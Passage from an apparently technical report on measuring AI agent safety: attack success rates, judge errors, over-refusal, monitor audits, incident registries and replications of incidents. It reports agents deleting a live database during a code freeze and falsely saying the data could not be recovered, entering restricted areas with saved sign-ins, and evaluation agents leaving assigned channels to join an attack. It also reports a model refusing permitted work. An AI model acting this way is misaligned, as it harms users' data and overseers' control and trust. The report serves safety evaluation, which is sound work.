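| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

The success rates per attempt are almost the same for coding and computer use, but the attacker succeeded at least once in a third of the coding scenarios and in only one of the computer-use scenarios. That one scenario accounts for all of the roughly 15 computer-use successes, and about one attempt in 13 worked there. A developer who saw only the overall 0.54 percent success rate for computer use would not know that she had one serious weakness to fix.

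The two rates can move in opposite directions. In some products, Anthropic adds probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In the coding test of another model, Claude Mythos 5, the probes reduced the share of successful attempts from 0.45 to 0.41 percent, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Chance may explain the rise, but a report with only one of these rates would not have shown the conflict.

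Repeated attempts also give a model judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless responses, the chance that it flags at least one of 100 harmless responses is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63 percent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrected the success rates of several jailbreaks for such false alarms. In one comparison, an attack that draws many responses and counts any success went from best to worst after the correction. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

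### The tasks a mechanism blocks

A mechanism that blocks everything would have an attack success rate of zero. The developer therefore also needs to measure how many ordinary tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, how many it completes safely during an attack, and how often the mechanism stops a harmless action.

It matters whether the agent completes its task during an attack, because disruption may be enough for the attacker. Suppose the mail filter cancels the weekly summary whenever it finds a suspicious message. This keeps contracts from leaking, but it also lets a stranger block every summary by sending one email a week.

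Anthropic tested its coding agent on 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones, running each ten times. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.4 percent of the malicious requests, compared with 89.0 percent for Opus 5. But Sonnet 5 helped with only 91.6 percent of the permitted requests, compared with 99.8 percent for Opus 5. Judging the models by refusals alone would favor Sonnet 5 and miss that it refused or failed about one permitted request in twelve.

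Requiring the user to confirm actions can also reduce the number of tasks an agent finishes. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm when a simulated user had to approve its actions, but it finished only 7 of 27 tasks (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without a defence. The two groups contained different mixes of tasks, so the difference is only a rough estimate of the effect of requiring approval.

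How much blocking is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. In the invented figures for the mail filter, it prevented 24 leaks in every 100 attacks and stopped 15 tasks from being finished in every 100 ordinary runs. If one run in 1,000 contains an attack, the filter prevents about 24 leaks and stops about 15,000 tasks over 100,000 runs. Most users would switch off a filter that stops more than 600 tasks for each leak it prevents, though a law firm might accept it.

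Many mechanisms have a threshold, and setting it to catch more attacks also causes more false alarms. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested a monitor model that audits an agent's actions and can stop the agent. The monitor flags a run after one "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones. Auditing every action caught 81.5 percent of harmful runs and wrongly flagged 11.8 percent of safe ones. Auditing only the actions picked out by a set of rules caught 72.8 percent of harmful runs and wrongly flagged 5.9 percent of safe ones.

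When the researchers stopped counting "suspicious" verdicts, the full audit caught 61.7 percent and the cheaper one 63.0 percent, so the full audit's advantage disappeared. Of the cheaper audit's 59 detections, 14 came from the model provider's safety filter refusing to process the audit request. If refusals didn't count, the cheaper audit's detection rate could be as low as 55.6 percent.

These tests used recorded runs from *OpenAgentSafety*. Zhang and colleagues kept only the 303 runs in which the state check and the judge agreed on whether the agent had completed a harmful action or behaved safely. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it removes the ambiguous runs, which are probably harder for a monitor to classify.

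### When two success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. In its account, a comparison is meaningful when the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its quantity accurately (measurement validity). A large sample doesn't help if either condition fails. For example, a new drug shouldn't be judged by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate, however many patients were studied.

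Published jailbreak studies contain a similar mistake. In one of them, a new method that varied the model's generation settings succeeded on 89 percent of harmful requests, and an older method succeeded on 31 percent. But the new method generated 392 responses to each request and was counted as succeeding if the response it selected as most promising was harmful, while the older method generated one response. A request that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

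Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repetition could achieve on its own. They sent unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with the randomness of its responses set high. At least one response counted as harmful for 83 percent of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88 percent on the same model with about 50 attempts. The two studies didn't use identical judges, so the five-point difference means little, but a new attack should at least beat repetition. The number of attempts also affects comparisons between mechanisms, because a filter tested with one attempt per scenario will look better than an equally good filter tested with 50.

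The goals have to be comparable as well. The earlier study used 160 supposedly harmful requests, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering its ten requests about political activities would clearly break the provider's policy in one case, arguably in seven and not in two. A high success rate on such requests is not evidence that a model is unsafe. Comparing categories of harm is also risky, because it may be much easier to get a model to answer the requests in one category than those in another.

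Even with identical goals and attempts, the judge can create a difference. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. The expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In the paper's example, two systems both have a true rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. For one system, the judge has a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16, which produces a measured rate of 46 percent. For the other, a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30 produce a measured rate of 60 percent. The second system looks much less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes about it.

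The choice of judge can also reverse which model ranks as more vulnerable. In another jailbreak study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, the attack success rate was 24 percent on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64 percent on Haiku and 36 percent on Sonnet with a model judge.

The developer of the mail filter has an easier comparison to make, since she can keep the model, the scenarios and the attack budget fixed and change only the filter. Suppose she uses a judge with a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, and the filter really reduces leaks from 30 to 6 percent. The judge will report a fall from 34.0 to 19.6 percent. If its error rates are the same with and without the filter, it shrinks the true difference by a factor of $\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$, here 0.6, and she can recover the true rates from

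$$\alpha = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

But the error rates may differ. If the filter leaves a notice that it removed suspicious text, the judge may label the run safe because of the notice. So she should check the judge against human labels separately for runs with the filter and runs without it. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy for each system and each attack method.

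Their argument doesn't apply to red-teaming that only looks for examples of a weakness, since nobody needs a rate for that.

Comparisons between companies are even harder. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* points out that the big developers publish prompt-injection results from different tests. Anthropic used Gray Swan's benchmark and attacker as well as its own browser test, while OpenAI used an internal evaluation of connectors.

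A shared benchmark removes only some of these problems. Anthropic writes that an attack was ten times as likely to succeed within 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. The published rates for a single attempt give a ratio of about fifteen. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include such safeguards, so this difference could only have favoured the competitors. But Anthropic warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro directly with the other models, because participants in the contest that supplied the attacks had already targeted it.

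Units can also differ within one publisher's results. On its public tracker, Gray Swan reports chemical misuse as the chance of a break within one attempt, and reward hacking as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4 percent on the first and 0.8 percent on the second, but this doesn't mean it is more likely to help with chemical weapons than to cheat.

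## Turning a reported incident into a test

Testers and contestants invented most of the scenarios described so far. Published incidents can also supply scenarios, including failures a tester might never think of, such as when the agent working in Summer Yue's mailbox lost her instruction while condensing its own history. But a news story leaves out much of what a usable scenario needs. A reporter usually knows what the agent destroyed, but much less about what it had access to and what it had read before it acted.

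### What the public records contain

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. Beatrice Nolan reported in Fortune (2025) that the agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he then restored it by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and announced that the company would automatically separate development and production databases.

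The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* describes all this in three sentences and links to five press reports. It mentions the freeze, the deletion and the false claim about recovery, but not the model, the agent's instructions or the commands it ran. At least three of the five reports rely on Lemkin's account, so they aren't five independent confirmations. The OECD's automatically written entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to "permanent data loss", which contradicts Nolan's report that Lemkin got the data back.

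Most entries give about as little detail as these. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the public databases mostly hold high-level information, which helps researchers identify trends but is of little use for finding causes.

More technical sources have gaps too. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 problem reports that users of coding tools posted on GitHub, and confirmed 547 safety failures. Many would never make the news. In one, an agent set up an expensive cloud database for a small project, and the developer noticed six months later, when he got a bill for $2,400 instead of about $30. But the people who post these reports often leave out the exact prompts, for privacy or because of the project's scope.

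### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) was designed to record details that the general databases leave out, such as who or what acted, through which kind of system, and what triggered the event. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source and found 602 candidates, which came to 487 records from 2022 to 2026 after they merged duplicates. Each record needs a sentence quoted from a source they could open, which proves that somebody made the claim but not that it is true.

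Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* separates realized harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated harm, in which someone showed that it could happen. The Replit deletion is realized harm. EchoLeak is demonstrated harm, because researchers showed in June 2025 that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything in it, but nobody documented harm to a customer. The registry's public site lists demonstrations but never counts them as harm.

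| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38 percent) involve realized harm. This percentage mostly reflects how many security researchers published their findings, rather than the chance that an agent incident does damage. Among the 336 records in which a system built on generative AI took the action itself, Kumar and colleagues found that 24 percent involved realized harm. The share rose to 40 percent when they left out the ten websites that supplied the most records. One of those websites had supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them with realized harm.

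The researchers warn against using the registry to estimate how often agents fail, because no one knows how many times agents ran without incident. The registry also can't show how well safety mechanisms work. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't report what happened to any control. Successes also rarely make the news, so if a cap on deletions saves a thousand mailboxes and fails in one, the only public record will probably be of the failure.

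The registry can show which kinds of failure a test suite leaves out. Kumar and colleagues tried this on InjecAgent, the suite of 1,054 injection cases by Zhan and colleagues. The registry distinguishes twelve attack surfaces, meaning the kinds of system through which an incident can happen. InjecAgent covers three of them, with 434 cases resembling office assistants, 434 resembling browser agents and 186 resembling coding agents. It has no cases for the other nine, which include memory stores and teams of agents. Even three overstates the coverage, because all the cases run in one generic program and Kumar and colleagues classified them by the tools the user's request needs.

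InjecAgent was designed to test injections, so every case also contains an attacker's instruction and none corresponds to the 92 safety failures that had no adversary. Passing all 1,054 cases therefore doesn't show whether an agent would delete a database during a code freeze. To test for that, Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, the permissions, the state of the system and the options for recovery, with no attacker's text. They advise against using counts of their records to set a benchmark's priorities. Their employer sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

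### The Replit report as a causal claim

A developer could take the Replit record and write a scenario about a deleted database, but she would have to guess why the agent deleted it. Wang and colleagues built a system called ROGUE-AI (November 2026) that tests such guesses. It treats an incident report $R$ as a claim about cause and effect,

$$C(R) = \langle T, E, H, a^*, h \rangle,$$

and for Replit the five parts are:

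- the task $T$, fixing a broken search in a demo application
- the environment $E$, a code repository during a freeze
- the hazard $H$, a set of software tests that use the production database
- the action $a^*$, running those tests
- the harm $h$, the loss of production records

The agent works in an isolated container with an ordinary command line. The preview, test and production versions share one database, which the agent can learn from a file in the repository, and the tests recreate the table of executives each time they run. So if the agent fixes the search and runs the tests to check its work, it deletes 1,206 invented records.

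In the matched control, the tests use a temporary database. The bug is still there, and so is the reason to run the tests. The effect of the hazard on a model $M$ is

$$\tau_M = \Pr[h \mid \mathrm{do}(H)] - \Pr[h \mid \mathrm{do}(\neg H)],$$

where $\mathrm{do}(H)$ means that the experimenter puts the hazard in place instead of looking for cases that happen to have it. A catalogue can't supply the second term, because it lists harmful events and not the uneventful sessions in which the databases were separate.

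Wang and colleagues tested five current models from four companies. The agents wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. But the models behaved very differently. GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in 66 sessions. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6, running inside the coding products that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, asked for permission first because of the freeze. A tester who had tried only these setups might have concluded that a shared database was safe.

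Masad's fix separates the databases, which suggests that the replication is right to treat a shared database as the hazard. It is less clear that Replit's agent triggered the deletion by running tests, since Nolan's article doesn't mention any. She reports that the agent admitted to running unauthorized commands after "panicking" over empty query results, though an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. The replication shows that a shared database can turn a routine step into a deletion, but not that the agent took this step in July 2025.

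### Five conditions for a valid replication

A replication needs the same kinds of checks as any other scenario and must also match the report. Wang and colleagues set five conditions.

| Condition | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable hazard | Some behaviour causes the harm when the hazard is present | A reckless script, and a model told to be reckless, must trigger the state check |
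| Harm needs the hazard | No behaviour causes the harm in the control | The same reckless runs must end without harm there |
| Minimal difference | The two versions differ only in the hazard | Code compares their files, tools and prompts |
| Natural path | Ordinary work on the task leads to the hazard, with no stronger push than the report describes | A model from a different company than the builder's walks through the task |
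| Fidelity to the report | Every element comes from the report or a primary source, and neutral defaults fill the gaps | A card links each element to a sentence in the report, and a build with an added rule, pressure or hint fails |

If the first three conditions hold, the difference between the two harm rates is an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect in that build. The last two determine whether the build represents the reported incident. Suppose the mail assistant's developer rebuilds Yue's case and adds a line telling the agent to clear the inbox quickly. She might still measure the effect of a large mailbox without bias, but Yue never gave that instruction, so the result would apply to a different incident.

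Language models carry out most of the process in ROGUE-AI, including the building and reviewing, and the researchers tested how well the checks catch errors. Of 26 builds from a trial of the system, the reviews and checks rejected all 8 with a serious fault, but also 11 of the 18 sound ones. The fidelity check caught 66 of 80 planted sentences that the reports didn't support, so about one in six such additions would get through.

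### From 253 reports to 108 replications

The system's search agents found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Another agent compared each one with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's own analysis or a victim's account. It confirmed 168 as recorded and 76 after corrections, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. In one of those two, according to a headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

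Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 were eligible for testing. To be eligible, an incident had to involve harm from an action the agent chose, and it had to be testable without training a model. The first condition excluded failures of the vendor's own infrastructure and agents with malicious owners. The researchers sorted the 199 incidents by setting and root cause into 38 classes, then used a fixed rule to pick those with the strongest evidence in each class, 56 in all. They rebuilt 55 of these and added 41 others from the same classes, for a total of 96. Some incidents have more than one version, so there are 108 replications.

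This selection covers many kinds of failure, but rare kinds make up a larger share of the replications than of the reports, because the largest class has 27 incidents and 14 classes have only one each.

Replicating an incident cost $3.28 on average, from the first search to the runs with five models. Running the whole set of replications on one more model costs between $0.54 and $47, depending on the model's price, so a vendor could afford to repeat it before every release.

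### What the 89 percent includes

Wang and colleagues report that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89 percent of its 108 replications. The five current models account for only part of that figure.

| Result | Replications |
|---|---|
| Supported with the five current models | 32 |
| Suggestive with the five current models | 23 |
| Harm with the five current models, but no control | 2 |
| Harm only with older or weaker models | 23 |
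| Harm only after changes to the replication | 16 |
| Never reproduced | 12 |

Each current model normally ran three times in each condition. The researchers call a replication supported if there was significantly more harm with the hazard than without it, after a statistical correction for multiple tests. They call it suggestive if the hazard condition produced some harm but the difference wasn't significant.

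A suggestive result may still come from a real hazard. Suppose 4 of 15 sessions with the hazard cause harm and none of 15 control sessions do. The probability of a split that extreme by chance is

$$\binom{15}{4}\Big/\binom{30}{4} \approx 0.0498,$$

which is barely below the threshold of 0.05 before the correction and probably above it afterwards. A hazard that causes harm in a quarter of sessions could therefore easily end up as only suggestive.

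The other 51 replications produced no harm with the five models. This limits how high the true harm rate could be, but not very tightly. With no harm in $n$ sessions, the upper end of the 95 percent interval is

$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2},$$

or about 20 percent for 15 sessions and 11 percent for 30. The fault may also lie in the replication. For 44 of the 51, an inexpensive model caused no harm in two or three sessions even when the researchers told it to follow every instruction it read.

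Diagnostic agents then read the transcripts of all 51. Where the current models seemed to have avoided the harm themselves, the researchers ran older or weaker ones, such as Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, and 23 replications then reproduced the incident with no other change. One of these incidents was a $441,000 cryptocurrency transfer that an agent had sent by mistake. Current models presumably no longer make these errors.

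If the replication itself seemed to prevent the harm, a builder could give the agent more turns, remove something that wasn't in the report or restore a detail that was. The control received the same change. Another 16 replications reproduced the harm after such changes. Three needed only more turns, and eight needed a detail of the product to be added. In four attacks, for example, data leaks only if the product automatically displays images in the agent's reply, a feature the reports hadn't mentioned.

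Of the 108 replications, 57 reproduced with current models and another 39 later, for a total of 96 (89 percent). A replication counts as reproduced if a single session causes harm, and the researchers kept trying until some model caused it or they ran out of permissible changes. That is a fair way to find out whether a reported incident is possible. The 57 (53 percent) are a better measure of whether today's agents still cause the harm, and the 32 (30 percent) are a better measure of statistical support for the reported cause.

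Some of the 32 also have flaws. Five lack a control that differs only in the hazard, so something other than the hazard may explain part of the difference in results. Two more are the mail-server cases in which the state check counts any sent mail as harm. That leaves at least 25 without these flaws.

### Why twelve never reproduced

In seven of the twelve incidents, an agent destroyed data or cloud resources. The reports give the harmful command but not the conversation and tool results that led the agent to run it. Whoever builds the test has to guess these, and if the guess gives the agent no reason to run the command, the agent won't run it.

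Three more incidents happened while companies were evaluating their own models, when an agent did something like reach a computer outside the test. Nothing in the reported task explains why. The last two incidents were injection attacks, including EchoLeak. Claude Haiku 4.5 called the planted requests attacks and refused to follow them.

The twelve reports may still be true. The original agent may have used a different model, and its history may have made the harmful step look sensible.

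Some incidents are also too large to recreate in full. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board that one agent had opened, and 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The attack depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's infrastructure that an offline test can't recreate. Wang and colleagues therefore tested only the first step, in which agents with an impossible task start using a channel they weren't assigned. Of 35 such agents, 11 posted requests for help when the configuration listed a message board, while none of 70 agents posted when it listed a read-only page instead.

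### Incidents that never become public

An incident has to pass through several stages before anyone can rebuild it as a test. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six: someone must detect the harm, recognize AI as the cause, keep a record and disclose it, and a database must pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. Biases at these stages multiply, so if a dramatic failure were twice as likely as a dull one to get through each stage, it would be $2^6 = 64$ times as likely to reach the database.

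According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the AI Incident Database can't reliably show what happened overall, because such collections reflect people's reporting habits more than the events themselves. Dramatic failures that hurt a well-resourced, English-speaking victim are the most likely to be reported. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) similarly notes that databases that depend on news stories tend to miss technical incidents.

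Which incidents get reported also depends on how open companies are. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR found 18 in its own evaluations, and 21 came from Anthropic's published documents about its models. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report. Wang and colleagues likewise count more incidents involving Anthropic and OpenAI than incidents involving any other vendor, partly because both companies report incidents from their own evaluations.

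This bias matters less for a test suite than for a failure rate, since a scenario can be useful even if the incident behind it was unusual. The danger is that the suite will omit failures nobody reported. The mail assistant's developer will find several stories about deleted inboxes, but perhaps none about an assistant that filed a few important messages in the wrong folder, because the users never noticed.

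### Does the replication depend on who builds it?

Incident reports rarely include the system prompt, the model's version or the earlier conversation, so anyone building a test from one has to fill the gaps. ROGUE-AI marks its defaults and keeps them neutral, but a generic system prompt may still make an agent more or less careful than the original one did.

To see how much such choices matter, the researchers had GPT-5.6-sol rebuild 11 incidents from their records without seeing the existing replications. Gemini 3.5 Flash, acting as the agent, caused harm in 11 of 30 sessions with the new versions, 11 of 33 with the old ones, and none of the controls. But the old and new versions gave the same result on whether an incident repeated for only 6 of the 11 incidents.

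Chance could explain some of this disagreement. If a build causes harm in a third of its sessions, at least one of three sessions will show harm about 70 percent of the time, and two identical copies of the build would agree only 58 percent of the time, which is close to 6 out of 11. But most builds don't seem to be that variable. When the researchers reran 15 replications at least 30 times each with GPT-5.6-luna, 12 of them caused harm either never or in at least 90 percent of sessions, so the builders' choices probably matter too. A harm rate averaged over many rebuilt incidents looks fairly trustworthy, but a developer shouldn't rely on one version of one incident. She could have two people build it separately and investigate if the results differ.

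GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing in 33 sessions with a rebuilt version of Yue's mailbox. The model may be more careful than the one Yue used, or the rebuilt mailbox may lack something that contributed to the original incident.

Published incidents may also be in a model's training data, so an agent could recognize the test and behave well. Wang and colleagues showed three models the opening of each replication and asked which incident it came from. The models identified the incident correctly for 12 of the 108 replications. Seven of those 12 were supported or suggestive, compared with 48 of the other 96, so recognition didn't obviously make the agents safer. Twelve cases are too few to rule out an effect, and a model might behave differently in a familiar situation even if it can't name the incident.

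### Replays and a vendor's attack suite

One simpler method is to replay the harmful commands and see whether a safety mechanism blocks them. Wang and colleagues describe how a company called Squidbrake does this by checking the commands from 12 incidents against its own rules. The test doesn't rely on a model's decisions, so it is fast and gives the same result every time. But it can't show whether an agent would choose those commands again or do the same damage with different ones.

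*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) replays a recorded run but lets selected steps run live. In one of its six examples, a user asks for a trade worth about $1,000, and the agent sells 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The replay repeats the model's recorded request and then runs the current version of the trading tool. The test fails with the original tool and passes once the tool limits the size of trades. If the tool's recorded response were replayed too, the test would fail even after the fix, because the new code would never run.

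The researchers also made 192 small changes to the corrected tools to see whether the tests would detect them. The tests caught 51, and none of the changes they missed let the recorded harmful action through. The main weakness of replay is that it tests only the recorded input, and most of the missed changes made no difference to that input. Suppose the mail assistant has a cap of twenty deletions an hour, and the developer tests it with a recording in which the agent deletes 200 messages. The test would still pass if someone raised the cap to 150. Chawla and Koul wrote all six incidents themselves and simulated the model's outputs, so their results show that the method works as designed but don't measure how many real failures it would catch.

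A third approach, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, takes attacks that the company's threat-intelligence team found in practice, generalizes them and inserts them into the professional tasks of an existing benchmark, GDPval. PromptArmor reports that attacks succeeded in 34.9 percent of cases across the first 21 models, ranging from 2.4 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4 percent for Grok 4.5. A suite built this way stays closer to current attacks than one built from old public collections. But unlike ROGUE-AI, it doesn't test a reported cause, and because it contains only attacks, it again leaves out the Replit deletion and every other failure that had no attacker.

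A developer who rebuilds an incident from her own system has a big advantage over these researchers, because she can keep the system prompt, the model's version and the full conversation that led to the harm. With that record, she can replay the incident to check that her fix blocks the original action. She can also build a live version with a matched control and rerun it whenever she changes the model.

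## Harm without an attacker, and which mechanisms reduce it

Nobody attacked Summer Yue's mailbox or the database that Replit's coding agent deleted. A test that recreates either incident has a hazard but no attacker, so it may seem out of place in an adversarial test suite.

A test without an attacker belongs in adversarial testing if the tester chose the hazard, as she would choose an attack, because it is likely to defeat the agent or its safety mechanism. Suppose the developer of a mail assistant fills a test mailbox with 5,000 messages because she expects the assistant to lose an instruction when it condenses its history. Like an attacker, she is looking for conditions in which the assistant fails. If a cap on deletions prevents the loss of messages, she can adapt by trying a task in which the assistant moves messages to a folder that empties itself every night.

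But the results need a different reading. An attacker who finds one weakness can keep returning to it, whereas an accident happens only when the hazard turns up in ordinary work. Let $\Pr[H]$ be the share of tasks that contain hazard $H$, with at most one hazard per task, and let $\Pr[h \mid H]$ be the chance of harm when it is present. The rates that matter are

$$\text{attacker: } \max_H \Pr[h \mid H], \qquad \text{accidents: } \sum_H \Pr[H]\,\Pr[h \mid H].$$

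If the assistant fails every time a mailbox is too large, but only one task in a thousand involves such a mailbox, this hazard causes harm in 0.1 percent of tasks. A test can estimate $\Pr[h \mid H]$, but the developer needs records of real use to estimate $\Pr[H]$.

### How often agents repeat reported accidents

Accidents caused most of the recorded harm. Among the 199 incidents eligible for ROGUE-AI, Wang and colleagues found 72 that had caused harm in the wild. Of these, 62 had no attacker and two were prompt injections. Prompt injections made up 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on shipped products. A test suite based on published demonstrations would therefore leave out most of the known causes of real harm. These counts may somewhat exaggerate the difference, since a company notices a deleted database but may never notice that an injected instruction leaked a document.

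In the 108 replications, the five current models caused harm in 18 to 33 percent of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 percent of the matched controls. These are the rates with the hazard, by type of replication:

| Model | No attacker | Injected instructions | Malicious or altered component |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 0% | 62% |
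| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 28% | 67% |

All five models caused more harm without an attacker than with injected instructions, although the difference for DeepSeek was one point. The most harmful replications, however, were attacks in which the user installed a tool or package that was malicious or had changed after approval. When all kinds of attack are combined, three of the five models caused more harm with an attacker than without one.

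Twelve replications of published injection attacks on shipped products caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. But the planted text reached the model in only 108 of the 166 sessions with logs, so about a third of those sessions didn't test the model's resistance. The attacker also didn't revise the text after a failure. The comparison is therefore between accidents and static injections, and an adaptive attacker would probably cause harm more often.

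The harm rate depended much more on the incident an agent faced than on the model it used. Differences between the replicated incidents explained 75 percent of the variation, and differences between the five models explained 2 percent. In a replication involving a government health portal, for example, the models used the browser's saved sign-in to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of 30 controls. Newer models may still be safer. On 63 of the replications, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12 percent of sessions, compared with 15 to 35 percent for the other five models.

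Nearly all these sessions ran in the researchers' own simple agent program. Only ten replications, all involving destructive actions, also ran in shipped products. These were OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, both running without approval prompts. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions and in none of 30 controls.

All six harmful sessions came from the same incident, in which a user wants documents reorganized but iCloud has moved their contents online and left placeholders on the computer. The agent copies the placeholders and deletes the originals. The user's check doesn't catch the loss because each copied placeholder has the right checksum. The same two models caused harm about as often in the researchers' program, in 3 and 4 of 30 sessions. This similarity is reassuring for these ten replications, but there is no such comparison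 for the other 98.

### Leaks during routine work

Two independent groups have also looked for harm in ordinary tasks. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents leak sensitive data when nobody is trying to steal it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) describes 12 tasks, six designed by each institute. In one, an assistant arranges a second meeting with another company and sends everyone a summary of the first. The meeting notes also include the fact that the assistant's company is considering suing the other one, which the assistant must share only with colleagues.

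Each institute used its own software to run all 12 tasks ten times on each of the same three unnamed models. Another model judged every run against separate lists of correctness and safety criteria. In Singapore's tests, 203 runs met every correctness criterion, but only 101 of those also met every safety criterion. In Korea's tests, the figures were 184 and 88. In both countries, about half of the correct runs mishandled data in some way, and a tester who checked only the finished work would have passed them.

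The safety results depended heavily on the choice of tasks. On the six tasks from Singapore, one of the models met every safety criterion in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of Korea's 60. On the six tasks from Korea, the same model did so in 33 of Singapore's 55 runs and 27 of Korea's 51. Someone who had seen only the results on Singapore's tasks would have concluded that this model could be trusted with confidential data.

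The software also affected the results. On Singapore's tasks, that model met every correctness criterion in 35 of 60 runs in one country and 21 of 60 in the other, even though the institutes had tried to align their environments. The researchers found that the judging model sometimes interpreted criteria differently from people, so the exact rates are less reliable than the general pattern.

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) covers far more models. Its 100 tasks are based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants, and most are set in a folder of around 200 realistic and often contradictory files. The study ran 19 models in up to five agent programs, for a total of 84,600 attempts. The agent failed at least one safety criterion in 17.1 percent of attempts. Safety failures were less common when the agent met every correctness criterion, but they still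 occurred in 11.2 percent of those attempts, compared with about 23 percent of the rest.

The safety failure rate ranged from 9.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 26.1 percent for GLM-5.3 Flash. It varied much less between agent programs, which averaged between 16.1 and 18.1 percent.

Not all of these failures are harms. In 76.4 percent of attempts at one task, agents failed a criterion that requires a plan to cover a child's school pickup. An agent can fail it by not mentioning the pickup. A task about freight bills is a better example of potential harm. In 40.2 percent of attempts, the agent failed a criterion against recommending a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total or the release of a payment that included the next month's charges.

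The judge in *ShellBench* also made mistakes. Human annotators agreed with it on only 10 of 17 sampled safety failures. But they found 3 failures among 84 sampled passes, and since passes are much more common, the true failure rate could be higher or lower than the reported one. Some of the folders contain phishing emails, so the benchmark isn't entirely free of attackers. It has no matched controls, so it can't show what caused a failure.

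### A warning, a rule and a neutral note

The developer still has to decide what to do about the accidents her assistant may cause. After an incident like Replit's, she could remind the agent of the code freeze, tell it more about the database or give it a safer way to run the tests. There is a plausible reason to think each of these would help.

Wang and colleagues tested such changes one at a time. For each of the five models, they took the 7 to 11 replications in which it had most often caused harm and ran each replication three to five times under each change. In one version, they showed the agent a warning after each tool result, naming the hazard and its consequence. For Replit, the warning was that the tests drop the production database.

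A warning could reduce harm for reasons unrelated to its content, because extra text after every result might interrupt the agent or make it more cautious in general. The experiment therefore also included a neutral note of equal length with no information about the hazard. The difference in harm between the neutral note and the warning measures the effect of the warning's content.

| Change | Harm rate, lowest to highest of the five models |
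|---|---|
| No change | 85–98% |
| Neutral note of equal length | 83–98% |
| Note that states the hazard without its consequence | 58–82% |
| Warning with the hazard and its consequence | 3–62% |
| Rule repeated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| Safe method available but not mentioned | 67–100% |
| Safe method named in the task | 17–60% |

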